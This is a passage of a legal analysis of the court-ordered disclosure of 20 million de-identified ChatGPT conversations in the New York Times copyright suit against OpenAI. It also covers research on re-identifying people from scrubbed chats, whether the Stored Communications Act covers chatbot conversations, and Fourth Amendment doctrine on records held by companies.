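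The November order contains almost no analysis of relevance or proportionality. OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, arguing among other things that the California judge in Anthropic's case never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for everything, because Anthropic had volunteered its sample. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) compared the order to letting someone who sues Google read the emails of Gmail users. The comparison leaves out that ChatGPT, unlike Google, writes half of each conversation, and that the publishers' claim is about the text it generated.

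On 3 December Judge Wang refused to change her ruling and gave the reasons it had lacked. She called users' privacy concerns "sincere" but found that handing over the conversations would place only a minimal burden on OpenAI and its users. The next day she directed OpenAI to give the same 20 million conversations to a second group of plaintiffs, authors who are suing over their books.

OpenAI took both rulings to Judge Stein, who upheld them on 5 January 2026. He applied the same lenient standard as for the preservation order and found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". His decision means only that Judge Wang's approach was permissible, so another judge could allow OpenAI's search proposal in a similar case without contradicting him.

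### Why a chat about dinner can be evidence of fair use

OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI argues that it used the articles to build something new, and that people use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to reading old news.

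A chat about what to cook for dinner supports that argument, because ChatGPT looks less like a substitute for a newspaper if nearly all chats are like that. If many users ask it to summarise the day's events, the publishers have a better case that it takes their readers, even if the summaries don't copy any sentences. Judge Wang reasoned that chats with no news text could therefore be relevant to fair use, and Judge Stein agreed.

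OpenAI accepted that such chats have some general relevance but argued that this did not justify disclosing all of them. It cited *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), a case about a weight-loss app in which another New York magistrate judge ordered the company to use search terms to find relevant chats. That judge wanted to avoid exposing users' "food anxieties" and other personal details. Judge Wang found the case different because she considered all 20 million ChatGPT conversations relevant.

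She was right that OpenAI had made ordinary use of ChatGPT an issue in the case. A company should not be able to tell a court that its users mostly do harmless things while withholding the evidence. But that does not show that the publishers needed the text of all 20 million chats, since estimating how people use ChatGPT takes far fewer.

Cochran's formula, which OpenAI had relied on earlier in the sampling dispute, gives the number needed:

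*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Here *n* is the sample size, *p* is the share being estimated, *e* is the margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In the worst case, when *p* is one half, a margin of one percentage point requires 9,604 random conversations. If the publishers wanted about 1,000 examples of a use that occurs in 1% of chats, 100,000 random conversations would be enough.

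Verbatim copying is too rare to study with a small sample, so the search for copied articles needed millions of chats. But a computer can do that search without anyone reading the chats that don't match. The court could have let the publishers' experts run their own searches over all 20 million conversations, open the matches, and read a random 100,000 in full. This would have addressed the publishers' distrust of OpenAI's searches and left more than 99% of the conversations unread.

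### The less intrusive route

OpenAI told Judge Stein that Judge Wang had not acknowledged its search proposal. He replied that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to order the least burdensome form of discovery, or to explain why she had rejected an alternative. He ruled that it was enough that she had "adequately explained her reasons" for ordering the entire sample, as quoted by Ars Technica.

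OpenAI's closest legal support was Rule 26(b)(2)(C)(i), which requires a court to limit discovery when a party can get the material from "some other source" that is more convenient, less burdensome or less expensive. OpenAI described the rule as applying when a party can get the material through "less burdensome" means. But OpenAI was proposing another method of searching the same source, so the rule did not clearly help.

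Judge Stein's reading of the law is therefore sound, but it did not require either judge to consider explicitly how much full production would add to the best narrower option. Proportionality depends on a request's likely benefit, which for full production is only that added value. If OpenAI's searches would have given the publishers nearly everything they needed, disclosing the remaining chats had little value to weigh against users' privacy.

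### The wiretap precedent

OpenAI relied most heavily on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010). Federal investigators had secretly recorded the phone calls of Raj Rajaratnam, a hedge fund manager, and Danielle Chiesi, who both faced criminal insider trading charges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was suing them separately, wanted the recordings. Some were of Rajaratnam talking to his wife, daughter and doctor, according to the privacy group EPIC. A trial judge ordered the pair to turn over all the recordings.

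The appeals court for New York reversed. It said the trial judge should have limited disclosure to relevant calls, since thousands of conversations involved hundreds of innocent people. It added that a protective order was not enough because it would not prevent the initial disclosure to the SEC and the other parties.

Judge Stein distinguished the ChatGPT dispute from the case about recorded calls in two ways. Investigators had recorded the calls secretly and possibly illegally, whereas nobody questioned OpenAI's right to hold its logs. Users had also "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which weakened their privacy interest, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026).

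Both differences are real, but neither resolves the appeals court's concern about irrelevant calls, which did not depend on the wiretaps being illegal. After another judge found in November 2010 that the wiretaps were lawful, the SEC renewed its request. Even then it asked only for "all relevant wiretapped communications", according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The ChatGPT order avoids the problem only if all 20 million conversations are relevant, so distinguishing it from the wiretap case depends on the broad view of fair use evidence.

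The point about voluntary disclosure is also weaker than it sounds, because a user who asks ChatGPT about a rash has chosen to tell OpenAI but not the newspapers and authors suing it. Still, people know that a chatbot receives what they type, and many can see their old chats in a sidebar, so they have less reason to be surprised that a record exists than someone whose phone the FBI has tapped.

### Users without a voice

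Less than five months after denying Aidan Hunt's motion to intervene, Judge Wang ordered the kind of disclosure Hunt had feared. The people whose chats were in the sample had no separate chance to object.

OpenAI argued that this gave the judge a greater duty to protect them. It quoted *Matter of New York Times* (1987), in which the appeals court said that protecting absent people's privacy "rests heavily upon the shoulders of the trial judge". Some of the 20 million chats may contain legally privileged material, such as a draft letter to a lawyer. The privilege belongs to the user, who is unlikely to know that it needs defending.

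OpenAI also accused Judge Wang of protecting the Times better than ChatGPT's users. In September 2025 she had refused to give OpenAI the logs of ChatExplorer, an AI tool that the newspaper's staff use. She found them neither relevant nor proportional, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025). OpenAI asked why the court should protect private information that journalists had typed, but not similar information from people who had no part in the lawsuit.

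Relevance explains much of the difference. Fair use depends on what OpenAI did with the articles, and Judge Wang thought the Times's use of its own tool was not relevant to that. It is harder to explain why the Times could have its lawyers contest each category of its logs, while users had to rely on OpenAI to contest theirs. Judge Wang could have appointed an independent lawyer to argue for users, or had a neutral expert check the scrubbed chats before their release.

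Corynne McSherry, a lawyer at EFF, worried about the precedent and predicted in the Ars Technica report *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users* that police and private litigants would soon go to OpenAI for chat histories, as they already do for search histories and social media posts. The January ruling supports that prediction only in part. It covers a de-identified sample in which no plaintiff was looking for a particular person, and it does not address requests for one named user's chats, such as a divorcing spouse might make.

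### Names, numbers and identifying context

De-identification has to deal with two kinds of detail. Direct identifiers, such as a full name, phone number or email address, identify a person by themselves. Identifying context consists of facts that are each common but rare in combination. Many people teach chemistry, but "I teach chemistry at the only school on the island, and my twins start there in September" may describe only one person.

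Software finds direct identifiers fairly well because they follow patterns. Context is much harder to remove because any fact might identify someone when combined with another, and deleting every such fact would make the chat useless as evidence.

Two OpenAI witnesses said in sworn statements that the company's de-identification process removes identifying information but is not designed to remove private facts that do not directly identify anyone. Medical details, source code and trading strategies can stay in the conversations. OpenAI's public statement, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, describes the process more broadly, saying it is meant to remove or mask identifying details "and other private information". The sworn description is more specific and shows that the court's "exhaustive de-identification" had limits.

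Re-identification is only one of the risks. If someone pastes a company's unreleased source code into ChatGPT, anyone who reads the conversation can learn the secret without knowing who pasted it.

A 2006 data release by the internet company AOL showed that context can identify people even when their usernames are removed. AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users for researchers, replacing each username with a number. All of one person's queries carried the same number, so readers could follow that person's interests over three months. Two New York Times reporters traced user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, partly through her searches for local landscapers and for people who shared her surname. OpenAI cited the episode against the Times in its appeal.

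The comparison with AOL is imperfect because AOL put its data on the open internet, while OpenAI's sample went to lawyers and experts. AOL also linked each user's searches together. If OpenAI's sample does not link conversations from the same account, a reader has less information about each person to combine. But people write whole paragraphs to chatbots, and one long conversation can reveal more than months of searches.

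### Re-identification with language models

The reporters in 2006 had to read the queries and follow the clues themselves, but language models can now do much of that work. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero, Balunović and Vechev (2023) gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer personal attributes such as location, age, income and occupation. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Running the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool first did not reliably prevent these inferences. Knowing someone's age and city narrows the search for who they are, though it does not identify them by itself.

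In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could identify the people behind online accounts. In one test they took people who had linked their Hacker News and LinkedIn profiles, removed the link, and had the model try to match the accounts again. In others they split up Reddit users' activity and had the model try to match the parts. The model extracted revealing facts from the text, searched for similar profiles and then compared the likeliest candidates. In the best case it found the right match for 68% of users, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

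Those accounts contained many posts by the same person, and the researchers knew that a match existed. A single ChatGPT conversation usually offers less evidence. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) comes closer to the court's sample because it used individual conversations with an AI. Anthropic had removed identifying details from 1,250 interviews that its Claude model conducted with professionals about their use of AI, then published them. Li used ordinary AI tools with web search to look for the research described in 24 of the interviews with scientists. The tools linked six interviews to specific publications, and some of these matches pointed to a single person.

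Scientists are unusually easy to trace because they publish their work under their own names, so a quarter is far too high an estimate for ordinary ChatGPT users. Still, the result shows that one scrubbed conversation can be enough to identify someone. Tracing the scientists required little skill, and the available models have improved since.

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations. They found personally identifiable information in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the code-editing requests they examined. People often paste in an email, a letter or a file without removing the names. WildChat's users had agreed to let researchers collect their chats in return for free access, so people who believe their chats are private may reveal more.

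*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the rest of a record a simulated attacker could recover from scrubbed text, starting with a few harmless facts about the record. A commercial tool from Microsoft failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical cases. The cases came from exam questions and are denser with clinical facts than most chats, so the percentage does not apply directly to chat logs. OpenAI uses its own custom tool and has published no error rate for it.

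### What a small error rate means for 20 million chats

Suppose that 10% of the 20 million conversations contain a detail that could identify someone, and that OpenAI's tool fully cleans 99% of those. Identifying details would remain in 20,000 conversations, or one in 1,000.

| Conversations with a missed detail | Number in a sample of 20 million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 |
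| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody outside the case knows the real rate. They count every chat that someone could trace, whether or not anyone does. A computer would probably process most of the 20,000 without a human ever opening them.

The smaller sample that the court said would protect users leaves out 100 million of the original 120 million conversations, but each one still included is as revealing as before. OpenAI made the same point, calling the reduction "cold comfort" to the users whose chats were still in the sample.

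### What the protective order adds

De-identification makes it harder to learn who wrote a chat. A protective order limits who can see the chats and deters those people from trying to identify the writers, because lawyers and experts who misuse the data risk court penalties and their careers. None of the re-identification studies includes that deterrent, because their purpose was to measure what a determined attacker could do.

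OpenAI says it gave access under tight technical controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing data not directly relevant to the case. Such controls matter more as AI tools improve, because an expert who cannot take the chats out of a secure system cannot easily feed them to a model that searches the web.

Together these measures probably protect users better than the scrubbing does, but they still let the people with access read a stranger's private conversation. Each additional group of plaintiffs brings more lawyers and experts, which creates more chances for a mistake or a theft, and a protective order does not deter hackers. A user whose chat leaks in scrubbed form may never find out, so the court may never receive a complaint.

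Judge Wang seems to have recognised that the protection was incomplete, since her November order told the parties to keep discussing further privacy measures. The risk to any one user from this use was probably small. The stronger objection is that the court accepted that risk for millions of people without showing that the publishers needed the text of all their chats.

### What the experts found in the logs

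OpenAI complied after the January ruling. Bloomberg Law reported that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more logs, from before OpenAI added its filter against reproducing books and articles. The request therefore had a clearer purpose than just enlarging the sample. The two orders together cover 108 million logs, close to the 120 million the publishers requested in July 2025.

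The first results became public when both sides asked Judge Stein to decide central questions without a trial. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, reported that the company's expert found only 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' works in the 20 million conversations. It also listed the rates that the publishers' experts calculated. The last column converts each rate into a number per 20 million.

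| Whose expert | Rate of verbatim copying | Per 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| New York Times and Daily News | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

The rate from The Intercept's expert works out to 0.4 reproductions in 20 million conversations, so it must come from a larger pool or a different way of counting. The rates are also hard to compare because the experts were looking for different publishers' works. But all of them are well below the 0.001% to 0.006% that the publishers had expected, or 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations.

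Part of the gap may arise because the publishers' estimate covered relevant chats, whereas OpenAI's count covers only word-for-word copying and leaves out close paraphrases. The sample also excludes deleted chats. Even a rate as low as 24 in 20 million would mean about 72,000 verbatim reproductions if it held across the 60 billion records that OpenAI described in 2025.

The sample has turned out to be useful to OpenAI, which fought its release. OpenAI repeated the count of 24 matches in a brief of 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure is more persuasive because the publishers' experts could examine the same conversations and reached a similar result.

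The publishers' July motion for sanctions over deleted logs also seeks to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI calls the motion an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). If Judge Wang grants it, the publishers will have obtained 20 million private conversations that OpenAI may not use in its defence. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Judge Stein had not ruled on fair use by 2 November.

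## Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot conversations

The New York judges weighed relevance, burden and privacy when they ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) gives courts less room to weigh such factors, because its ban on disclosing the content of users' communications has no exception for civil lawsuits. But Congress wrote the 1986 Act with email and rented computing in mind. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision directly addressing whether the Act protects a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot. In December 2026 a California judge came close to the question but did not settle it.

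### Two kinds of provider

The Act covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service (ECS) gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications", as an email provider does. A remote computing service (RCS) provides the public with "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. In 1986, a business might have used an RCS by sending its payroll records to a company with a bigger computer.

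One company can be both an ECS and an RCS. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a California federal court treated Facebook and MySpace as an ECS for messages that users had not yet opened and as an RCS for messages they had. This distinction made more sense for early email. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, explain that users once had to download their messages within perhaps 30 days or lose them. People now leave messages on a server for years. Hinz (2012), in *A Distinctionless Distinction*, argues that the division does not work.

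A chatbot resembles both kinds of service the Act covers. The user exchanges text with OpenAI's server, which also processes the text and stores the conversation. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a 2026 privacy conference panel whose members thought many chatbots were probably both. They conceded that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are technical and outdated.

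### What the Act forbids and what it lets the government compel

An archived manual from the U.S. Department of Justice describes three main parts of the Act. Section 2701 makes unauthorised access to certain stored communications a crime. Section 2702 limits what providers may disclose voluntarily, and Section 2703 sets the procedure the government must follow to compel disclosure.

Under Section 2702, a user's protection depends on how the provider holds the content:

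- An ECS provider may not disclose content in "electronic storage". The Act defines this as temporary storage incidental to transmission, or storage "for purposes of backup protection".
- An RCS provider may not disclose content that it holds "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the customer. The Act adds a condition that the customer has not authorised the provider to access the content for other services.

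The exceptions include disclosure to the intended recipient, with the user's consent, when necessary to run the service, and in some emergencies. Pell and Salgado infer that Congress meant the list to be complete, because it includes even exceptions that anyone would have assumed, such as letting an email provider deliver a message to its recipient.

The exceptions listed in the Stored Communications Act (SCA) do not include civil subpoenas, and courts have generally refused to add them. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), a copyright case in the same New York court that later heard the ChatGPT dispute, the judge refused to order YouTube to hand over users' private videos, even though YouTube was the defendant. If the SCA covers ChatGPT, the order to produce 20 million conversations is hard to reconcile with that decision.

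Vandelist, by contrast, argues in *Status Update* that Congress never intended the Act to limit civil discovery and that judges extended it that far.

Section 2703 may not require police to get a warrant for every chat. It gives weaker protection to content more than 180 days old. According to Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, some interpretations also let the government obtain content without a warrant once the user has accessed it. People read most chatbot answers as soon as they appear, so under those interpretations the statutory warrant requirement would protect very few of them. Pell and Salgado want Congress to require a warrant for all content.

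### The case that the Act applies

To bring a ChatGPT conversation under the disclosure ban, a lawyer has to establish four things:

1. A message to a machine is an electronic communication.
2. The prompt and the answer are its contents.
3. OpenAI is an ECS or RCS provider.
4. OpenAI stores the conversation in a way that meets the conditions in Section 2702.

Pell and Salgado argue from the legislative history that a chatbot conversation can be an electronic communication even though no other person takes part. Congress knew that people would upload data for their own use, to store it or have a computer process it, and it defined electronic communications broadly enough to include this. Information can qualify "even if there is no second party or communicant", they write in a passage that Pfefferkorn (2026) quotes in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*.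 This is persuasive, because the remote computing service (RCS) category, which covers services such as processing a business's payroll records, would make little sense if every communication needed two people.

Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* adds an argument from cases about websites. When someone visits a website, the browser and a server exchange information, with no human at the other end. Courts have treated these exchanges as electronic communications for more than 20 years. They have disagreed more about what counts as content, but search queries and text typed into web forms, which are both much like prompts, have qualified.

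The RCS part of Section 2702 expressly includes material "created by means of computer processing of communications received" from a customer. That phrase describes a chatbot's answers well, although the user did not write them and Congress was not thinking of language models.

The website cases are less useful for showing that OpenAI is a covered provider. Many of them concern the wiretap rules that Congress updated in the same 1986 law. Those rules share the SCA's definition of a communication but not its conditions on storage. In a 2005 case about the airline JetBlue, a New York federal court held that a company does not become an ECS merely by running a website through which customers send it information. The court found that JetBlue was not an RCS either. The argument for treating OpenAI as an RCS is stronger, because a chatbot company sells the processing itself, whereas an airline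 sells flights.

When Homeland Security Investigations sought its 2025 warrant for ChatGPT data, the agent's affidavit cited the SCA's definitions and its rules on compelled disclosure. Pfefferkorn suggests treating this as a concession by the government that the Act covers AI companies, but lists reasons for doubt. The agent cited the ECS and RCS provisions together without saying which kind of provider OpenAI was. He worked in a field office in Portland, Maine, and may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants.

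The government probably also had a practical reason to cite the SCA. An ordinary federal warrant mostly reaches property in the judge's own district, while the SCA lets a court in Maine issue a warrant to a company in California. The government therefore benefited from treating OpenAI as a covered provider. But an agent's affidavit does not bind a court, or the agent's own department in a later case.

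Another of Pfefferkorn's examples is weaker. The FBI used a warrant to get a stalking suspect's prompts from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The warrant is sealed, so the public doesn't know whether it relied on the SCA. Even when investigators think the SCA doesn't apply, they have reason to seek a warrant because the Fourth Amendment may require one.

Most specialists lean towards the view that the Act covers chatbot conversations. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* simply lists OpenAI with Google, Meta and Verizon as companies that the 1986 law governs. Colorado Lawyer says courts are likely to agree, but it relies partly on *Frank v. Gaos*, a case about Google search queries that settled without a ruling on whether queries are protected.

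### Where the 1986 categories fit badly

The case for coverage is weakest on storage. If the provider is an electronic communication service (ECS), the chat must be in temporary storage during transmission or in storage for backup. ChatGPT keeps a conversation long after delivering the answer, so the chat meets the first condition only briefly. "Backup" usually means a second copy, but the copy on OpenAI's server is often the only one.

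According to Pell and Salgado, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, and the Fourth Circuit have both read "backup" broadly. They held that a provider stores data for backup when it keeps the data so that the user can access it. A chat in someone's ChatGPT history seems to meet that test. A chat that the user has deleted, and that OpenAI keeps only because of a court order, is less likely to meet it.

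The RCS rule applies only if the company holds the content "solely" to provide storage or processing to the customer, but AI companies may also use chats to train later models, improve safety or choose advertisements.

Pell and Salgado, writing about social media, argue that scanning content for security threats or relevant advertisements is just another form of processing. Their argument works for a scan that protects the user's own account, but less well for training a model on chats, because improving a future model for everyone is not obviously a service to the person who typed the chat.

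They also interpret the condition about authorised access unusually. They take "solely" to matter only if the user has not authorised other uses, so a user who permits those uses keeps the protection. This is hard to accept because it would sometimes give users more protection for allowing a company more access.

If training is the obstacle to RCS protection, a court could find that the Act covers some ChatGPT conversations and not others. Someone who has opted out of training, or a business whose contract forbids it, would have a better claim to protection than someone who allows it.

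### The business-purpose theory in Snap v. Superior Court

A California court has already ruled that the Act did not cover a company because the company had its own interest in its users' data. Adrian Pina, charged with murdering his brother Samuel, wanted two years of Samuel's social media posts and messages. His lawyer hoped they would show Samuel was violent, which would support a claim of self-defence. Snap, which runs Snapchat, refused the subpoena, and Meta ignored it, according to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*.

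The trial judge ordered both companies to give the court the material to review. He treated the public defender's office as a "governmental entity" and found probable cause, in effect giving the defence its own search warrant. The California Court of Appeal rejected that reasoning in July 2024 but held, more sweepingly, that the companies' ability to access and use customers' information "takes them outside the strictures of the Act". The California Supreme Court had left this question open in a 2020 case about Facebook.

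The appeals court applied the idea, which it called the business purpose theory, to both kinds of provider. It held that the ECS protection did not apply because Snap and Meta stored messages for their own profit as well as for backup. The RCS protection did not apply either, because those commercial uses meant the companies did not hold the messages "solely" for storage and processing.

Pell and Salgado object that almost everything a company does has a profit motive, so an email provider that scans attachments for viruses would lose the Act's protection for its users' messages. The provider could then sell those messages to a data broker without violating the Act, and a hacker who stole them might escape prosecution under Section 2701. They add that Congress expected private companies to run these services and passed the Act partly to make customers trust them. The objection is a good one,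 though Salgado consults for Meta on the Act, as the article discloses.

The objection to the court's reading is strongest for the ECS rule, which does not contain the word "solely". The RCS rule does, so the court's reading has some basis there. The theory would also be easier to apply to a chatbot that trains on conversations than to an email service that scans for viruses.

Pina also had a real grievance, because the prosecutor could have obtained the messages with a search warrant but chose not to, while the defence had no equivalent power. Pell and Salgado suggest Congress could create a special court order for defendants, with notice to the user and private review by a judge. This would address the unfairness without removing everyone else's protection.

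The case went to the California Supreme Court, where EFF joined the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla in a brief defending the Act's protections. The ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued that California's own electronic privacy statute would not adequately protect people if the decision stood. The Wikimedia Foundation and groups from Pakistan and India joined another brief, which Yamada describes in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications*.

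Pina's lawyers told the court that the companies had misread the Act, according to MLex's *Snap, Meta can't shield information because it's digital* (2025). The companies replied that the text was unambiguous and that every court to address the question had held that the Act bars disclosure in response to civil and criminal subpoenas, according to MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act* (2025). The California Supreme Court does not appear to have published a decision as of early December 2026. Any decision would influence California's state courts, but federal judges can interpret the federal statute independently.

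### The ruling of 3 December 2026

Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in the Northern District of California, had to consider whether the Act covers ChatGPT when OpenAI tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs secret. The plaintiffs, who include the British Columbia government, accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence. OpenAI had banned the shooter's first account months before the attack.

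US courts presume that the public may see the records in a case. To overcome that presumption, OpenAI and Altman needed specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the "general history of access" and the public policies favouring disclosure, CP24 reports. Judge Corley found that they had not shown such reasons. She called a "blanket" request to seal the logs "particularly inappropriate" because media coverage had already revealed many of the conversations. The magazine Mother Jones had published two articles about them that autumn.

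She rejected three arguments for secrecy:

- **The police investigation.** OpenAI cited the continuing investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Neither the RCMP nor the British Columbia government had asked the judge to seal the logs, and the province opposed sealing.
- **British Columbia privacy law.** The judge found OpenAI's "vague reference" to this law unconvincing. The motions had been pending for more than a month, and no person or institution in the province had asserted a privacy interest.
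- **The Stored Communications Act.** OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

The judge allowed narrow redactions the plaintiffs requested, including of conversations with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. She refused their request to redact "potential minor sexual content". A central issue in the lawsuits was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including when she allegedly asked for violent sexual fantasies.

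She set the release for 8 December, except for the logs about weapons and explosives. The two sides have 14 days to meet and discuss a "narrowly tailored proposal" for filing those under seal.

OpenAI wanted secrecy, so it had to show that the Stored Communications Act applied. The court rejected that argument because OpenAI failed to show this, but it did not hold that the Act excludes ChatGPT, so the Act may still cover it.

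OpenAI could also have failed on any one of the four points needed for coverage, so its failure does not establish that ChatGPT is neither an ECS nor an RCS. A district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district, so another company, or OpenAI with a fuller argument, could still persuade a court that the Act applies.

A sealing dispute was also a poor setting for the question. Section 2702 restricts what providers may disclose to any person, so a provider would normally raise it before the other side receives the chats. Once the logs are in the court record, the judge has to decide what the public may see, and the Act has no rule about sealing exhibits. Still, litigants seeking chats from OpenAI can now quote a federal judge who considered the company's SCA argument and was not persuaded.

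### What depends on the answer

| Request or disclosure | If the Act applies | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Police demand for a chat's text | Section 2703 applies. Police need a warrant for recent chats, but some interpretations require less for old or already-read ones | The Constitution, state law and company policy set the limits |
| Civil subpoena to the company for a chat's text | The company may not comply without the user's consent or another exception | Ordinary rules on relevance, proportionality and privilege apply |
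| Voluntary disclosure by the company | The Act bans it unless an exception applies, such as consent or an emergency | The Act does not ban it, though a contract or another privacy law might |

Police would lose some powers if the Act did not apply. The Act lets them demand that a company preserve records for 90 days and seek a court order for non-content data. The government therefore has a reason to want AI companies covered, even though coverage brings restrictions.

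Users would depend more on each company's own policy, which vary. Pfefferkorn notes that OpenAI insists on a warrant, while xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". The Act is also weaker than it looks, because it does not require courts to exclude evidence that police obtained by breaking it. A user can sue a provider for an unlawful disclosure, but a provider that relied in good faith on a warrant or court order has a defence.

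In civil cases, the Act mainly changes whom a litigant must ask for chats. It does not stop one side from demanding the other side's own chats. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court ruled that the city controlled text messages stored by its pager company because it could request them, and ordered the city to authorise their release. Colorado Lawyer expects the same reasoning to apply to anyone who can log in and export a chat history. An opponent may therefore still get the same conversation, but the user will know about the demand and can object. The difference is greatest for people who are not parties to the lawsuit, like the users in the New York sample.

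Account details are easier to get. Even if the Act applies, it lets a provider give non-content records to private parties.

The Act would add the most protection against voluntary disclosure, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and not a company that decides to sell chats. Under the Act, foreign governments generally have to obtain content from US providers through a treaty request that a US judge approves, though the United Kingdom and Australia can go directly to the company under special agreements. Pervaiz (2026), in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, notes that the ECS and RCS definitions also shape US foreign intelligence surveillance under Section 702, so a ruling on chatbots could have consequences beyond lawsuits and police warrants.

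### How OpenAI handles civil requests

In April 2026, OpenAI published instructions for people who want user data for a civil case (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts subpoenas and orders from the Santa Clara Superior Court and the federal court for the Northern District of California. A litigant from another state must first have a California court adopt the demand. Litigants seeking data on users in the European Economic Area or Switzerland must serve OpenAI's Irish company under Irish law and the applicable cross-border rules.

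OpenAI asks that requests specify the account, the records and the period. It warns that a name, phone number, postal address or IP address alone may not be enough to find an account, and it may reject requests that are incomplete or too broad. It promises to notify users before disclosing anything, "where legally possible and appropriate".

If the user is the litigant's opponent, OpenAI says it "may" object until the litigant has exhausted efforts to get the data directly from the user. In many two-party disputes, this would have much the same effect as the Act. But the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to objecting, and it gives less protection to a user outside the lawsuit, who has no part in discovery.

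OpenAI does not mention the SCA or say that it will refuse civil demands for the text of chats in these instructions. It promises to produce information "only as permitted under applicable laws", which lets it rely on the SCA in one case and not in another.

Courts can also block a subpoena without deciding whether the SCA applies. In June 2026 a New York state judge, Rhonda Fischer, quashed a subpoena for the ChatGPT records of John Recchio, a former company president representing himself in a business dispute. She ruled that the chats were protected work prepared for the litigation, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). The plaintiffs said they would appeal. That protection helped Recchio because he had used ChatGPT to prepare his case, whereas the SCA, if it applies, would stop OpenAI from handing over chats on any subject.

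## Constitutional privacy and warrants that search for a prompt

If courts decide that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) does not cover chatbots, users will rely mainly on the Fourth Amendment to stop police from taking their chats without a warrant. The Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government, so it offers little protection against a newspaper or a former business partner who wants the same chats for a lawsuit.

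Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also be specific, a requirement called particularity. These rules apply only when police conduct a "search" in the constitutional sense, and the government has often argued that collecting records from a company is not one.

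### Privacy in records that a company holds

The modern test for a search grew out of *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the FBI recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though no agent had entered the booth. Under the test, police conduct a search when they intrude on something a person tried to keep private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

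Two decisions in the 1970s limited the test. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given the information to the bank and taken the risk that it would tell the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this to the phone numbers a caller dials, since the phone company receives them. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine. Applied literally, it would let police read almost everything people now store with technology companies.

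In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Ohio, held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a commercial provider. Police in its region therefore need a warrant for those emails, even where the Stored Communications Act requires less. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) treats *Warshak* as the main precedent for chat logs, because a prompt is also something a person wrote and entrusted to a company.

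The Supreme Court set its own limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to, and the Court held that taking seven days of these records was a search. The records revealed far more about a person's life than cheques or dialled numbers. The Court also thought that people do not really choose to share them, because a phone creates them automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one. The Court called its ruling narrow, and lower courts then struggled to decide what else it covered.

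### Chatrie v. United States

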